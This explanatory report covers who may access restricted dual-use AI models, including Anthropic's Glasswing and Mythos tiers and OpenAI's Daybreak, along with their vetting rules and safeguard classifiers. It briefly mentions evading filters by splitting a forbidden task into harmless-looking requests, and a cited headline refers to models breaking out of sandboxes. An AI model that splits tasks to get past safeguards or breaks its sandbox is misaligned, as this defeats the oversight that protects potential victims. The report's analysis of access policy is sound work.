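# Who should get access to restricted dual-use AI models: qualification rules and organisational policy

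## Dual-use AI models and restricted access

A dual-use capability is an ability that can be used to protect or to harm. The term comes from export control, where it covers goods with civilian and military uses. In AI it refers to things a model can do, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or predicting the effects of a change to a virus. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two American AI companies, concluded that some of their models had become too good at such work to be sold without restrictions. Each now uses capability-gated access, reserving certain models, or less restricted versions of them, for users it has approved. A restricted programme is the application, rules and contract through which a developer (the company that trains the model) grants this access.

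### What makes a capability dual-use

Some software mistakes, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider take over a machine or read private data. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Anyone who wants to repair a vulnerability first has to find it and show that it is real, most convincingly with a working exploit. Attackers do the same work, but then use the exploit to break in instead of writing a patch.

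Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security. OpenBSD's maintainers can use such a finding to fix the bug, but a criminal who found it first could have exploited it before anyone knew to guard against it.

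The biological example comes from gene therapy, where researchers use adeno-associated viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. They look for genetic changes that improve the virus without spoiling its protein shell. Anthropic's launch announcement of 9 June 2026 described a test in which models had to predict how a given change would affect the shell's assembly, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic had not trained its models for the task, yet they outperformed protein language models, which are specialised for work on proteins. By November a successor, Mythos 5.2, had developed a method that accurately modelled the structure of 28 out of 34 such shells, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

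Anthropic warned that the same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus, but the evidence for this is weaker than for software. Anthropic calls shell assembly the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and a correct prediction leaves all the laboratory work to do, whereas a working software exploit can be run immediately.

In both cases, the developer can seldom tell the purpose of a request from its wording. An engineer testing her employer's payment server and a thief testing somebody else's may type the same sentence, and a filter that checks only the wording must allow both or refuse both. Anthropic made this point in June about the queries of security professionals and biologists. The developer therefore has to consider who is asking, and needs rules for who gets access.

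### Three ways to limit it

The simplest way to restrict a dual-use model is to withhold it from general release. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it had no plan to make the model generally available. Under an initiative named Project Glasswing, it gave the model to Amazon Web Services, Apple, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and several other large companies for defensive work, along with roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. Withholding a model requires no filter that can tell good requests from bad ones. This made it attractive in April because Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). However, defenders outside the group go without the model, and the flaws it could help them fix remain.

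A developer can also release the model to everyone with safeguards, meaning trained refusals, automated filters and monitoring that limit what the model will do for a user. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, relies heavily on classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (the training of a rival model on Claude's outputs). When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable, and the user is told about the switch. In the current version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8 in most applications, while flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5.

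Anthropic tuned these filters to be cautious and admitted that they would catch harmless requests. At launch, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than the previous version, with a fall of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards remain as robust as before, but this is the company's assessment of its own product. The averages also don't show how much the frequency of blocks varies between users. An accountant may never encounter one, while a penetration tester, who attacks clients' systems with their permission, will encounter them constantly because penetration testing is one of the activities the classifiers are designed to block.

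According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, as it stood on 25 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that strong protections in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to all users, while organisations with beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened, so an approved organisation gains almost nothing from Mythos outside the sensitive subjects.

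It is safer to describe Mythos as the same model as Fable, with certain safeguards lifted depending on the customer. When the pairing began in June, Glasswing partners received the model without its cybersecurity safeguards, while Anthropic planned to give biologists a version that lifted the biology safeguards but kept the cybersecurity ones. Mediasat therefore goes too far in describing Mythos 5.2 as free of Fable's restrictions.

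A test on another model, Claude Opus 5.5, shows how much the safeguards alone can change. Anthropic ran it on ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results by access tier, a tier being a level of permission with its own uses and requirements:

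| Setting | Trials blocked, out of 50 | Trials completed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The last figure is close to the model's 67.6% success rate without safeguards, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Ten challenges is a small set, and Anthropic ran the test itself. The challenges also resemble attacks, so the 46 blocks under Defense Access are roughly what Anthropic would want. Prospective applicants cannot use that number to judge how often the tier interrupts ordinary defensive work.

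Every member of the public who uses Fable 5.2 is sending requests to the model that vetted organisations know as Mythos 5.2, so a reliable way past the classifiers would give access to much of what Anthropic holds back. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, by contrast, presents a model trained specifically to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities, with access through a restricted programme named Daybreak. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays a report by the trade publication CyberScoop, OpenAI says that this model outperforms its general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most cybersecurity tasks even where Astra does not refuse. If so, somebody who defeated Astra's safeguards would still lack part of the capability.

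According to Help Net Security, Claude Enterprise customers without approval can also use Mythos 5.2 indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have been fixed. These customers get the model's findings on their code but not general use of the model.

### From Mythos Preview to the programmes open in December

The present programmes took shape in about eight months of 2026.

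- 7 April: Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and confined it to Project Glasswing.
- Between April and June: Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, a step that Anthropic lists without a date.
- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners.
- Later in June: a US export directive barred foreign users from Fable 5 days after its launch, and Anthropic suspended access to both models.
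- Around 1 July: Fable 5 returned worldwide, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026).
- Summer, undated: Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved it.
- 11 August: OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers and put a more advanced cybersecurity model in the higher one, as Moon (2026), in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, reported.
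- 1 September: Fable 5.1 went on general release and Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).
- 6 October: Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then given vetted teams reduced safeguards on weaker models, as CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* explains.
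- 5 November: OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers of Daybreak's higher tier and promised it to the rest of that tier within weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.
- 9 November: Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to everyone and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations.
- Going into December: security teams could apply to the Cyber Verification Program or to Daybreak, and biomedical researchers to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

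Access widened over the year. In April, about fifty organisations had Mythos Preview. By October, Anthropic expected many companies that do defensive security work to qualify for its lowest tier, and aimed to answer them within a few days. In June, however, a government-imposed suspension reduced access. A customer that moved its work to Mythos 5 on launch day lost the model within days, regardless of Anthropic's view of that customer.

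### Three separate decisions

Discussion of these programmes tends to run together three decisions that belong to different people.

A developer, sometimes jointly with a government, decides which organisations get access. It has to judge whether an applicant is what it claims to be, does legitimate work and can prevent unauthorised people from using its access.

Each organisation decides for itself whether to apply, and eligibility alone is a poor reason to do so. Anthropic's generally available models can already review code, patch known issues, search the user's own source code for vulnerabilities and sort security alerts. But the restricted model does add some capability. In a test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The two were roughly level on Anthropic's other cybersecurity evaluations, according to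 a footnote reported by Mediasat, although Anthropic also publishes a clear lead for Mythos on the multi-stage test, 76.3% to 67.6%.

Access has drawbacks as well as benefits. One condition of use is that, by default, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. The findings can also be a burden. Glasswing partners uncovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, each of which someone has to repair. An organisation's remediation capacity is the number of confirmed flaws it can repair in a given time. If this capacity is small, a stronger model mostly adds to the list of known but unrepaired flaws, which attackers would have reason to steal.

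An approved organisation then has to decide which of its staff may use the model. A developer that vets an electricity company learns very little about the contractor who joined its network team last month. Under Red Team Access, for example, participants may test only systems they are authorised to assess, and only the company knows which of its engineers hold that authorisation and for which systems.

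The dispute over admission has produced four views.

- A few critical defenders should have access, because everyone else depends on their software and infrastructure and they need time to repair it before attackers acquire comparable models.
- Anyone who passes verification should have access, because most of the systems that need protection belong to organisations that no shortlist would include.
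- Users whom a government approves should have access, because a private company has neither the intelligence nor the authority to judge risks to national security.
- Everyone should have access through general release, because attackers can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, and restrictions then bind mainly the defenders.

Some security researchers have made a narrower version of the last complaint. They say the limits on Daybreak's defender tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch. This argument supports looser limits on defenders without committing the researchers to general release.

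The developers do not hold a single view either. In November 2026 Anthropic sold Fable 5.2 to the public, offered Defense Access to security teams that passed its checks, and kept its least restricted tier for a small group of organisations that it reviewed with the US government.

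## Choosing a small group of critical defenders

Anthropic filled its least restricted tier with the members of Project Glasswing. Help Net Security reported that they joined the tier in October 2026 without a new review for the models they already used. Anthropic had originally chosen them by how much harm a breach of their software would cause.

### The case for a short list

Most organisations run software that someone else wrote. A hospital that learns of a flaw in its operating system can do little but wait for a patch, while a vendor that finds the flaw can protect every customer at once. Attackers exploit the same dependence. Intruders slipped malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, a maker of IT management software, and it reached about 18,000 organisations. Anthropic argued in its progress report *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) that fixing its partners' code reduces risk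 for billions of end users.

A patch protects only the customers who install it. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026), Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular warned of advisories arriving faster than companies' maintenance schedules could absorb them. But customers would need to install the patch regardless of who found the flaw.

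Vendors of critical software should get access first. Anthropic had no safeguards for Mythos Preview that it considered sufficient, so preventing misuse depended mostly on choosing who could use it. Each additional user might misuse the model or have a password stolen, and a developer can vet fifty organisations far more closely than fifty thousand. Even with a short list, unauthorised users gained access to the model in April. Anthropic also expected the exclusion of others to be brief. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

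All of this assumes that Mythos Preview could do something that public models could not. The software developer Simon Willison thought it could, citing a test on flaws in the Firefox browser in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Willison called extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off, but also noted that declaring a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz.

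The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a fantastic PR move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A November study of Glasswing, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), cites independent evaluations that put Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities substantially ahead of every model released during the period the study covers. Schneier was writing about finding flaws, while the Firefox test measured exploiting them, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Anthropic conceded that public models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities. The case for limiting access to a short list of defenders is therefore stronger for a model's ability to exploit flaws than for its ability to find them.

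### Who got into Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch page of 7 April, names eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. About 40 other recipients brought the first group to about 50. Members could scan their own code and open-source code, and attack their own systems to test them.

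AWS customers could not apply for access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), only organisations on an initial allow-list had access, and account teams would contact them directly. Maintainers of open-source software could apply separately through the Claude for Open Source programme.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for its own model. Once the credits ended, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security bodies, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

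The White House blocked the first attempt at expansion, according to the forum post *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, roughly quadrupling the membership to about 200. The new members included suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors the first group had barely covered.

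Anthropic also said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the newcomers were vendors whose code other organisations rely on. For example, BeyondTrust (2026) announced that it would use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in its own products, which control who may use administrators' accounts and other privileged logins. An intruder who defeats such a product may gain control of the systems it protects.

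By August, Anthropic was planning with the US government to add more organisations that protected critically important infrastructure and met strict security controls. CNA reported that Specialized Access, the tier members entered in October, is for organisations authorised to test safety-critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks. Most members had qualified under a different criterion. A browser maker, for example, may not be authorised to test power grids, even though its product could put a billion people at risk.

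### Differential access

The reasoning behind Glasswing predates the project. A framework published in June 2025 calls it differential access, which means shaping access to AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The framework argues that developers often considered only how a capability could be misused, not which defenders could safely use it. If developers refuse everyone access, attackers may still get the capability by stealing a model, building their own or using a slightly less capable open one, while defenders remain without it. The framework calls this an offensive overhang.

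It sets out three grades of access, which developers can blend:

- **Promote access** suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer releases them openly or encourages defenders to adopt them, for example with financial incentives.
- **Manage access** suits the middle of the range. The developer checks identities and gives different users different permissions.
- **Deny by default** suits capabilities that would give a poorly resourced criminal the power of a state. Only a few selected defenders get in, after rigorous vetting and under continuous monitoring.

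The choice of defenders depends largely on what the model can do. The framework rates this on a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The scale runs from 0 (no cybersecurity skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model's overall score is its highest in any area, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. The choice also depends on the developer's goal. For example, software developers and researchers are needed to clean up open-source code, and network monitoring teams to catch intruders.

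The developer then judges each candidate on criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much depends on the organisation, measured by factors such as market share, number of users and the essential services that rely on it. Maturity covers the organisation's own security and its capacity to use an AI tool. The developer gives top priority to "keystone defenders", which score high on both, and to critical organisations with low maturity, such as many energy companies. Independent researchers and bug hunters come next, because they have the skill but less depends on them. Under managed access, they would also be among the first to lose access to the model if its capabilities rose sharply.

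In April, Glasswing was close to deny by default for keystone defenders, and in June it expanded into sectors where low maturity is common. Access alone may do little for a power company whose control systems are decades old, cut off from outside networks and run by people with no AI expertise. Under the framework, it is therefore better to reach such companies through the equipment makers and security contractors that serve them. Anthropic described a similar approach in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published on 21 August. It began working with security firms to build the model into their products, so that customers receive patches or alerts but cannot prompt the model directly.

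The framework is a proposal, and nobody had tested it on a model like Mythos when the framework was published. It lists factors without assigning them weights, so two developers could follow it and still disagree about whether a regional hospital network should get access before a second cloud provider.

### What Anthropic published and what it decided privately

After the launch, the trade site Tech Jacks Solutions complained that Anthropic had not published its criteria for membership. The June announcement provided some of the missing information.

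| Matter | Published by June 2026 | Left to Anthropic's discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an attack | Potentially catastrophic for every partner; over 100 million people affected for most | How it made the estimates, and why it admitted partners below that figure |
| Applicant's own security | New members must meet security requirements | What the requirements are |
| Geography | More than 15 countries, with wider reach intended | Which countries, and in what order |
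| Next in line | Essential infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software, safety testers | How many of each, and when |
| Membership | The eleven launch partners | Whether to name the others |

ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* noted that Anthropic identified neither the new partners nor their countries. Withholding the names is defensible, because a public list of everyone who holds the model would give targets to anyone who wants to steal it. The case for withholding the security requirements is weaker, because a water company that Anthropic turns down cannot tell whether it was too small, too insecure or in the wrong country, and so does not know what to fix before trying again.

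At launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of private and public organisations might eventually be best placed to run such projects. The joint reviews with the US government since October add a second reviewer, but European and Asian applicants still depend on an American company and the American government.

### Partners with a stake in Anthropic

Private selection is more troubling when the developer does business with the companies it selects. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA are investors in Anthropic, and the first three also sell access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. Any partner that keeps using the model after its credits run out becomes a paying customer. Tech Jacks Solutions objected that the coalition's members were not neutral participants. Being selected has commercial value even for a company with no shares in Anthropic. BeyondTrust, for example,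 announced its selection in a press release.

The trade publication ComplexDiscovery pointed out that the June expansion came a day after Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing. The timing is weak evidence that the listing motivated the expansion, because Anthropic had already announced in May that it planned to expand.

The reply is that these companies run the most widely used software, so an impartial list would include them anyway. The 2025 framework, published ten months before Glasswing, offers a rough check. It profiles Apple, Microsoft, Linux, AWS, CrowdStrike and Cisco as examples of keystone defenders, and all six were in Glasswing's launch group, Linux through its foundation. By the framework's figures, Windows ran on 73% of desktop computers and AWS had about 30% of the world's cloud infrastructure market. Excluding Amazon because it owns part of Anthropic would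 leave AWS customers less safe.

Reach is enough to explain the choice of the largest companies, but it explains much less about the other choices, where candidates differ little in reach. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and Palo Alto Networks has large competitors that were not on the list. A commercial tie could decide such a choice, and outsiders have no way to check whether it did.

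The reply also depends on partners passing on what they learn. Their customers get the patches, but a rival with a similar flaw benefits only if someone warns it. Glasswing partners initially worked under confidentiality agreements. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* quoted a letter in which Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others". In May Anthropic allowed partners to share their findings publicly, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

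### Who the criterion misses

Choosing defenders by the number of people affected favours large organisations. A small supplier of control software to regional waterworks could endanger two million people and still fall far below a threshold of 100 million. National operators in small countries would also fall short. ComplexDiscovery lists reported members in fourteen countries, including Belgium, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland. These four have fewer than 40 million inhabitants combined, so even a company that served all of them would not reach the threshold. Anthropic may have chosen exporters there, counted indirect effects abroad or admitted some partners on other grounds.

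Open-source maintainers pose a different difficulty. Their software can easily qualify as critical, but they lack the staff to fix the flaws a model finds, so giving them a stronger model would mostly add to their backlog. For example, wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library, is in billions of devices, and Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. Several open-source maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average.

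Anthropic has instead scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and had outside security firms check many of the serious findings before they reached maintainers. In August it added a $35 million fund for organisations that help maintainers secure their software. The fund again pays in Claude credits, which can help people write patches faster but can't be used to pay reviewers.

The launch group was also heavily American, with all eleven named partners headquartered in the United States. This is partly because American companies make so much of the world's software. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, did not have access at launch and got it only after weeks of negotiation, according to *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, a blog post by the software vendor SoftwareSeni. RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations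 In 15 Countries* lists ENISA among the June additions, along with NATO, Samsung and SK Telecom. Tech Brew reported that European banks without access became sales prospects for OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that external researchers did not receive Mythos and had to work with public models. Few of them could qualify under a test based on how much harm a breach of their own systems would cause, yet they find flaws in other people's software and can check a developer's claims. Schneier criticised the May report because Anthropic withheld the details and asked readers to trust the company.

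When Anthropic announced that it was expanding Glasswing to about 200 members, it also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities and tools.

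## Opening access to anyone who passes verification

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI published *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which argued for admitting far more people and rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted objective criteria and strong identity checks, with more automation over time. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to its programme, then called Trusted Access for Cyber and later made part of Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets to use them.

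On this view, a developer should admit everyone who can prove their identity, a legitimate purpose and adequate security. The developer asks a freelance bug hunter and a cloud provider the same questions, and does not rank them by how many people a breach would hurt.

### Why verify instead of selecting

The main argument for opening access is the number of defenders who need it. Anthropic's estimate implies that for every member Glasswing had in June, at least a thousand defenders need advanced cyber tools. Patches from large vendors help these defenders, but much of what they run is their own. A hospital's booking system may consist of code that a contractor wrote years ago, and no vendor with access to Mythos has a reason to look at it. The hospital also has to configure its network, read its alerts and investigate break-ins itself.

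A short list also depends on guessing who will be attacked. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio said that Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models during the incident, and that Daybreak's lower tier closed this gap. It does so only for organisations that apply before they need help, because even a two-day review is slow once an intruder is inside the network.

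Published criteria would also address some of the complaints about Glasswing, since applicants would know what to fix and a developer would have less room to favour its investors. OpenAI has only partly achieved this. According to its Daybreak help page, as of 30 November 2026, it considers identity, risk and intended use, but also the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. To assess that last factor, OpenAI has to judge an applicant's importance, much as Anthropic did when it chose the members of Glasswing.

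*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, adds that identity checks deter some malicious users and let a developer cut off anyone who tries to get around the safeguards. The checks could plausibly deter opportunists, who can find an easier tool. Cutting off access is less useful, because a user who has already obtained a working exploit keeps it.

OpenAI did not extend its principle to its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. In the same April post, it limited that model to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. In November, OpenAI said "thousands" of security professionals were in Daybreak, The Vanguard USA reported. That figure is too vague to show how much the programme has grown since April, but it suggests that most of the defenders in Anthropic's estimate are still not in it.

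### From bank customers to AI users

These checks come from banking, where governments impose "know your customer" (KYC) rules to stop criminals from laundering money through anonymous accounts. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of expert opinion, included a proposal that AI laboratories also screen customers before letting them use powerful models.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, develops the comparison with banking in more detail. Under the American Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. It asks for proof, such as a government-issued document, and checks the name against lists of known or suspected terrorists. It applies enhanced due diligence to higher-risk customers, such as those with ties to certain countries,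 and may ask who ultimately owns a company, search the news for links to crime and review past transactions. The paper suggests that AI developers could do the same, reviewing a user's past queries instead of transactions.

Verifying an applicant's identity gives a developer little information about how they plan to use the model. To assess purpose, Shah and colleagues borrow from universities, many of which require researchers to submit protocols for dual-use experiments to a review body. A developer would first study the threats and weigh costs against benefits to decide which uses justify access. Each applicant would then submit a statement of intended use for review.

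Anyone can write a respectable statement of intended use, so the developer would keep checking whether the user's queries match it. Banks look for connections from sanctioned countries, sudden jumps in activity and changes in who owns an account, and AI developers can look for the same signs. When American banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers avoided the reports by splitting larger sums across days or accounts, and lawmakers then made the splitting itself a crime. A user of an AI model can likewise divide a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless, but a developer, unlike lawmakers, can only respond by closing the account.

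Banks also report suspicious activity to the authorities, who can compare reports from many banks. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions sharing the names of refused applicants in its published rules, so someone turned away by one company may be able to try the other.

Shah and colleagues also suggest that a developer can spare most users these checks by releasing a capable model widely and requiring permission only when someone tries to use a dual-use capability. Anthropic's pairing of Fable and Mythos works roughly like this, since members of the public don't need verification unless the filters block their request. The DeepMind paper is a proposal, and Shah and colleagues describe access controls for AI as an emerging area with many untried options.

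### The rules of the two programmes

The table combines Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) with OpenAI's help page. The first column gives the date on which the rules were as shown.

| Tier | Who may apply | Permitted work | User limit | Main evidence | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access (2 December 2026) | Organisations and individuals | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking vulnerabilities | None by default; an individual's access covers only that person | Proof of identity or business registration; description of security work | Two days |
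| Anthropic Red Team Access (2 December 2026) | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, development of exploits and other offensive tools | 75 | The above, plus proof of the organisation's standing and testing record | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
| Anthropic Specialized Access (2 December 2026) | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure; research into the most severe techniques | 25 | Authority to test such systems; list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow | None; joint review with the US government |
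| OpenAI Daybreak Blue (30 November 2026) | Organisations, governments and adults applying as individuals | Vulnerability triage, code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | None listed | Identity and trust information; intended defensive work | None listed |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red (30 November 2026) | Businesses and other organisations | Advanced authorised security assessments; controlled vulnerability research | None listed | As for Blue, with no separate list | None listed |
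| GPT-6 Cyber (30 November 2026) | Daybreak Red organisations, with separate approval | As for Red, using GPT-6 Cyber | None listed | Security setup that OpenAI has verified | None listed |

OpenAI began with the stronger commitment to objective criteria, but Anthropic now publishes the more precise ones. An applicant to Daybreak learns that OpenAI may ask about the organisation, its security skills and its planned work. An applicant for Red Team Access can read a list of acceptable documents:

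- **An in-house red team** has to show that its organisation takes security seriously. It can submit the cybersecurity section of an annual report, a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 Type II report (both come from outside audits), or a paid bug bounty programme at least a year old. It also names its leader, gives its headcount and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Finally, it proves its skill with professional certificates, public research or a redacted test report.
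- **An established testing firm** needs one proof in its own name. This can be a recent credit for a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws), the authority to issue CVE numbers, full membership of FIRST, an association of incident response teams, or an accreditation such as CREST.
- **A smaller testing firm** without any of these must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services and employ two testers with offensive security certificates. It also supplies a client reference, a redacted contract or a redacted report from the past 12 months.
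- **A government red team** provides the same evidence as an in-house team, except for the proof of a wider security programme.

Matching one of these descriptions does not guarantee approval. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Individuals applying for Defense Access must show a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must supply their legal name, address and registration number, and an owner or administrator of the organisation's account must submit the application. The published requirements don't include certificates or test reports, but when the tier opened in October, Help Net Security reported that individual researchers needed a record of reporting vulnerabilities.

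Few infrastructure companies need Specialized Access. Running a power grid does not qualify an operator for it, and Anthropic directs most such operators to Defense Access.

#### Security conditions and the change on 15 December

Anthropic also requires applicants to attest to their own security. For Defense Access, they confirm that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and promise to replace API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach a model, at least every seven days. Red Team Access adds requirements for phishing-resistant authentication, company accounts, devices under the organisation's control, background checks and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access further requires single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

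From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant authentication, such as a hardware key that does not work on a fake login page. Anthropic will stop accepting static or long-lived API keys. It recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program gets a short-lived credential through the organisation's own identity system. A small charity that qualified in November by using text-message codes and changing its API key weekly will no longer meet the conditions.

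Anthropic's instructions for the two higher tiers conflict. Organisations must replace API keys every week under the application requirements, but turn them off under the set-up steps. Applicants would be wise to plan for the stricter instruction, which is to turn keys off.

OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September. It publishes less about its requirements for organisations, but those with GPT-6 Cyber can connect through the API only from approved IP addresses.

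#### Working for clients

Approval for either programme covers an organisation's own security work by default. At Anthropic, a company that wants to serve clients must first obtain a tier, then apply separately for each service or product. Anthropic aims to reply in about a week. It accepts two kinds of application. In a managed service, the applicant's staff operate Claude, review the results and hand over finished work. In a constrained product, available only with Defense Access, customers use a defensive tool but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model.

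Red Team Access permits penetration testing, but a firm that tests other companies' systems needs a second approval before it can use Claude on paid work. Anthropic can remove a firm that serves a client without this approval. A company that hires outside testers cannot lend them its own access, because Anthropic expects the testing firm to apply.

OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak users from serving customers and directs companies that want to do so to a separate partner programme. In August, it allowed firms such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks to build its models into security products and client services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. A small consultancy can pass verification for its own work but still lack these firms' tools when it competes with them for clients.

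#### What approval buys

Approval for the lowest tier gives users different access at the two companies. All three of Anthropic's tiers include Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that vary by tier. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user's organisation also has approval for Red. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red itself.

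OpenAI has also become stricter about individuals. In August, it described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations. By 30 November, individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few had access to Red as an exception. OpenAI warns that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access.

Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Both companies keep further safeguards in place after approval. Customers who want zero data retention have to arrange it separately.

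### How often the models still refuse

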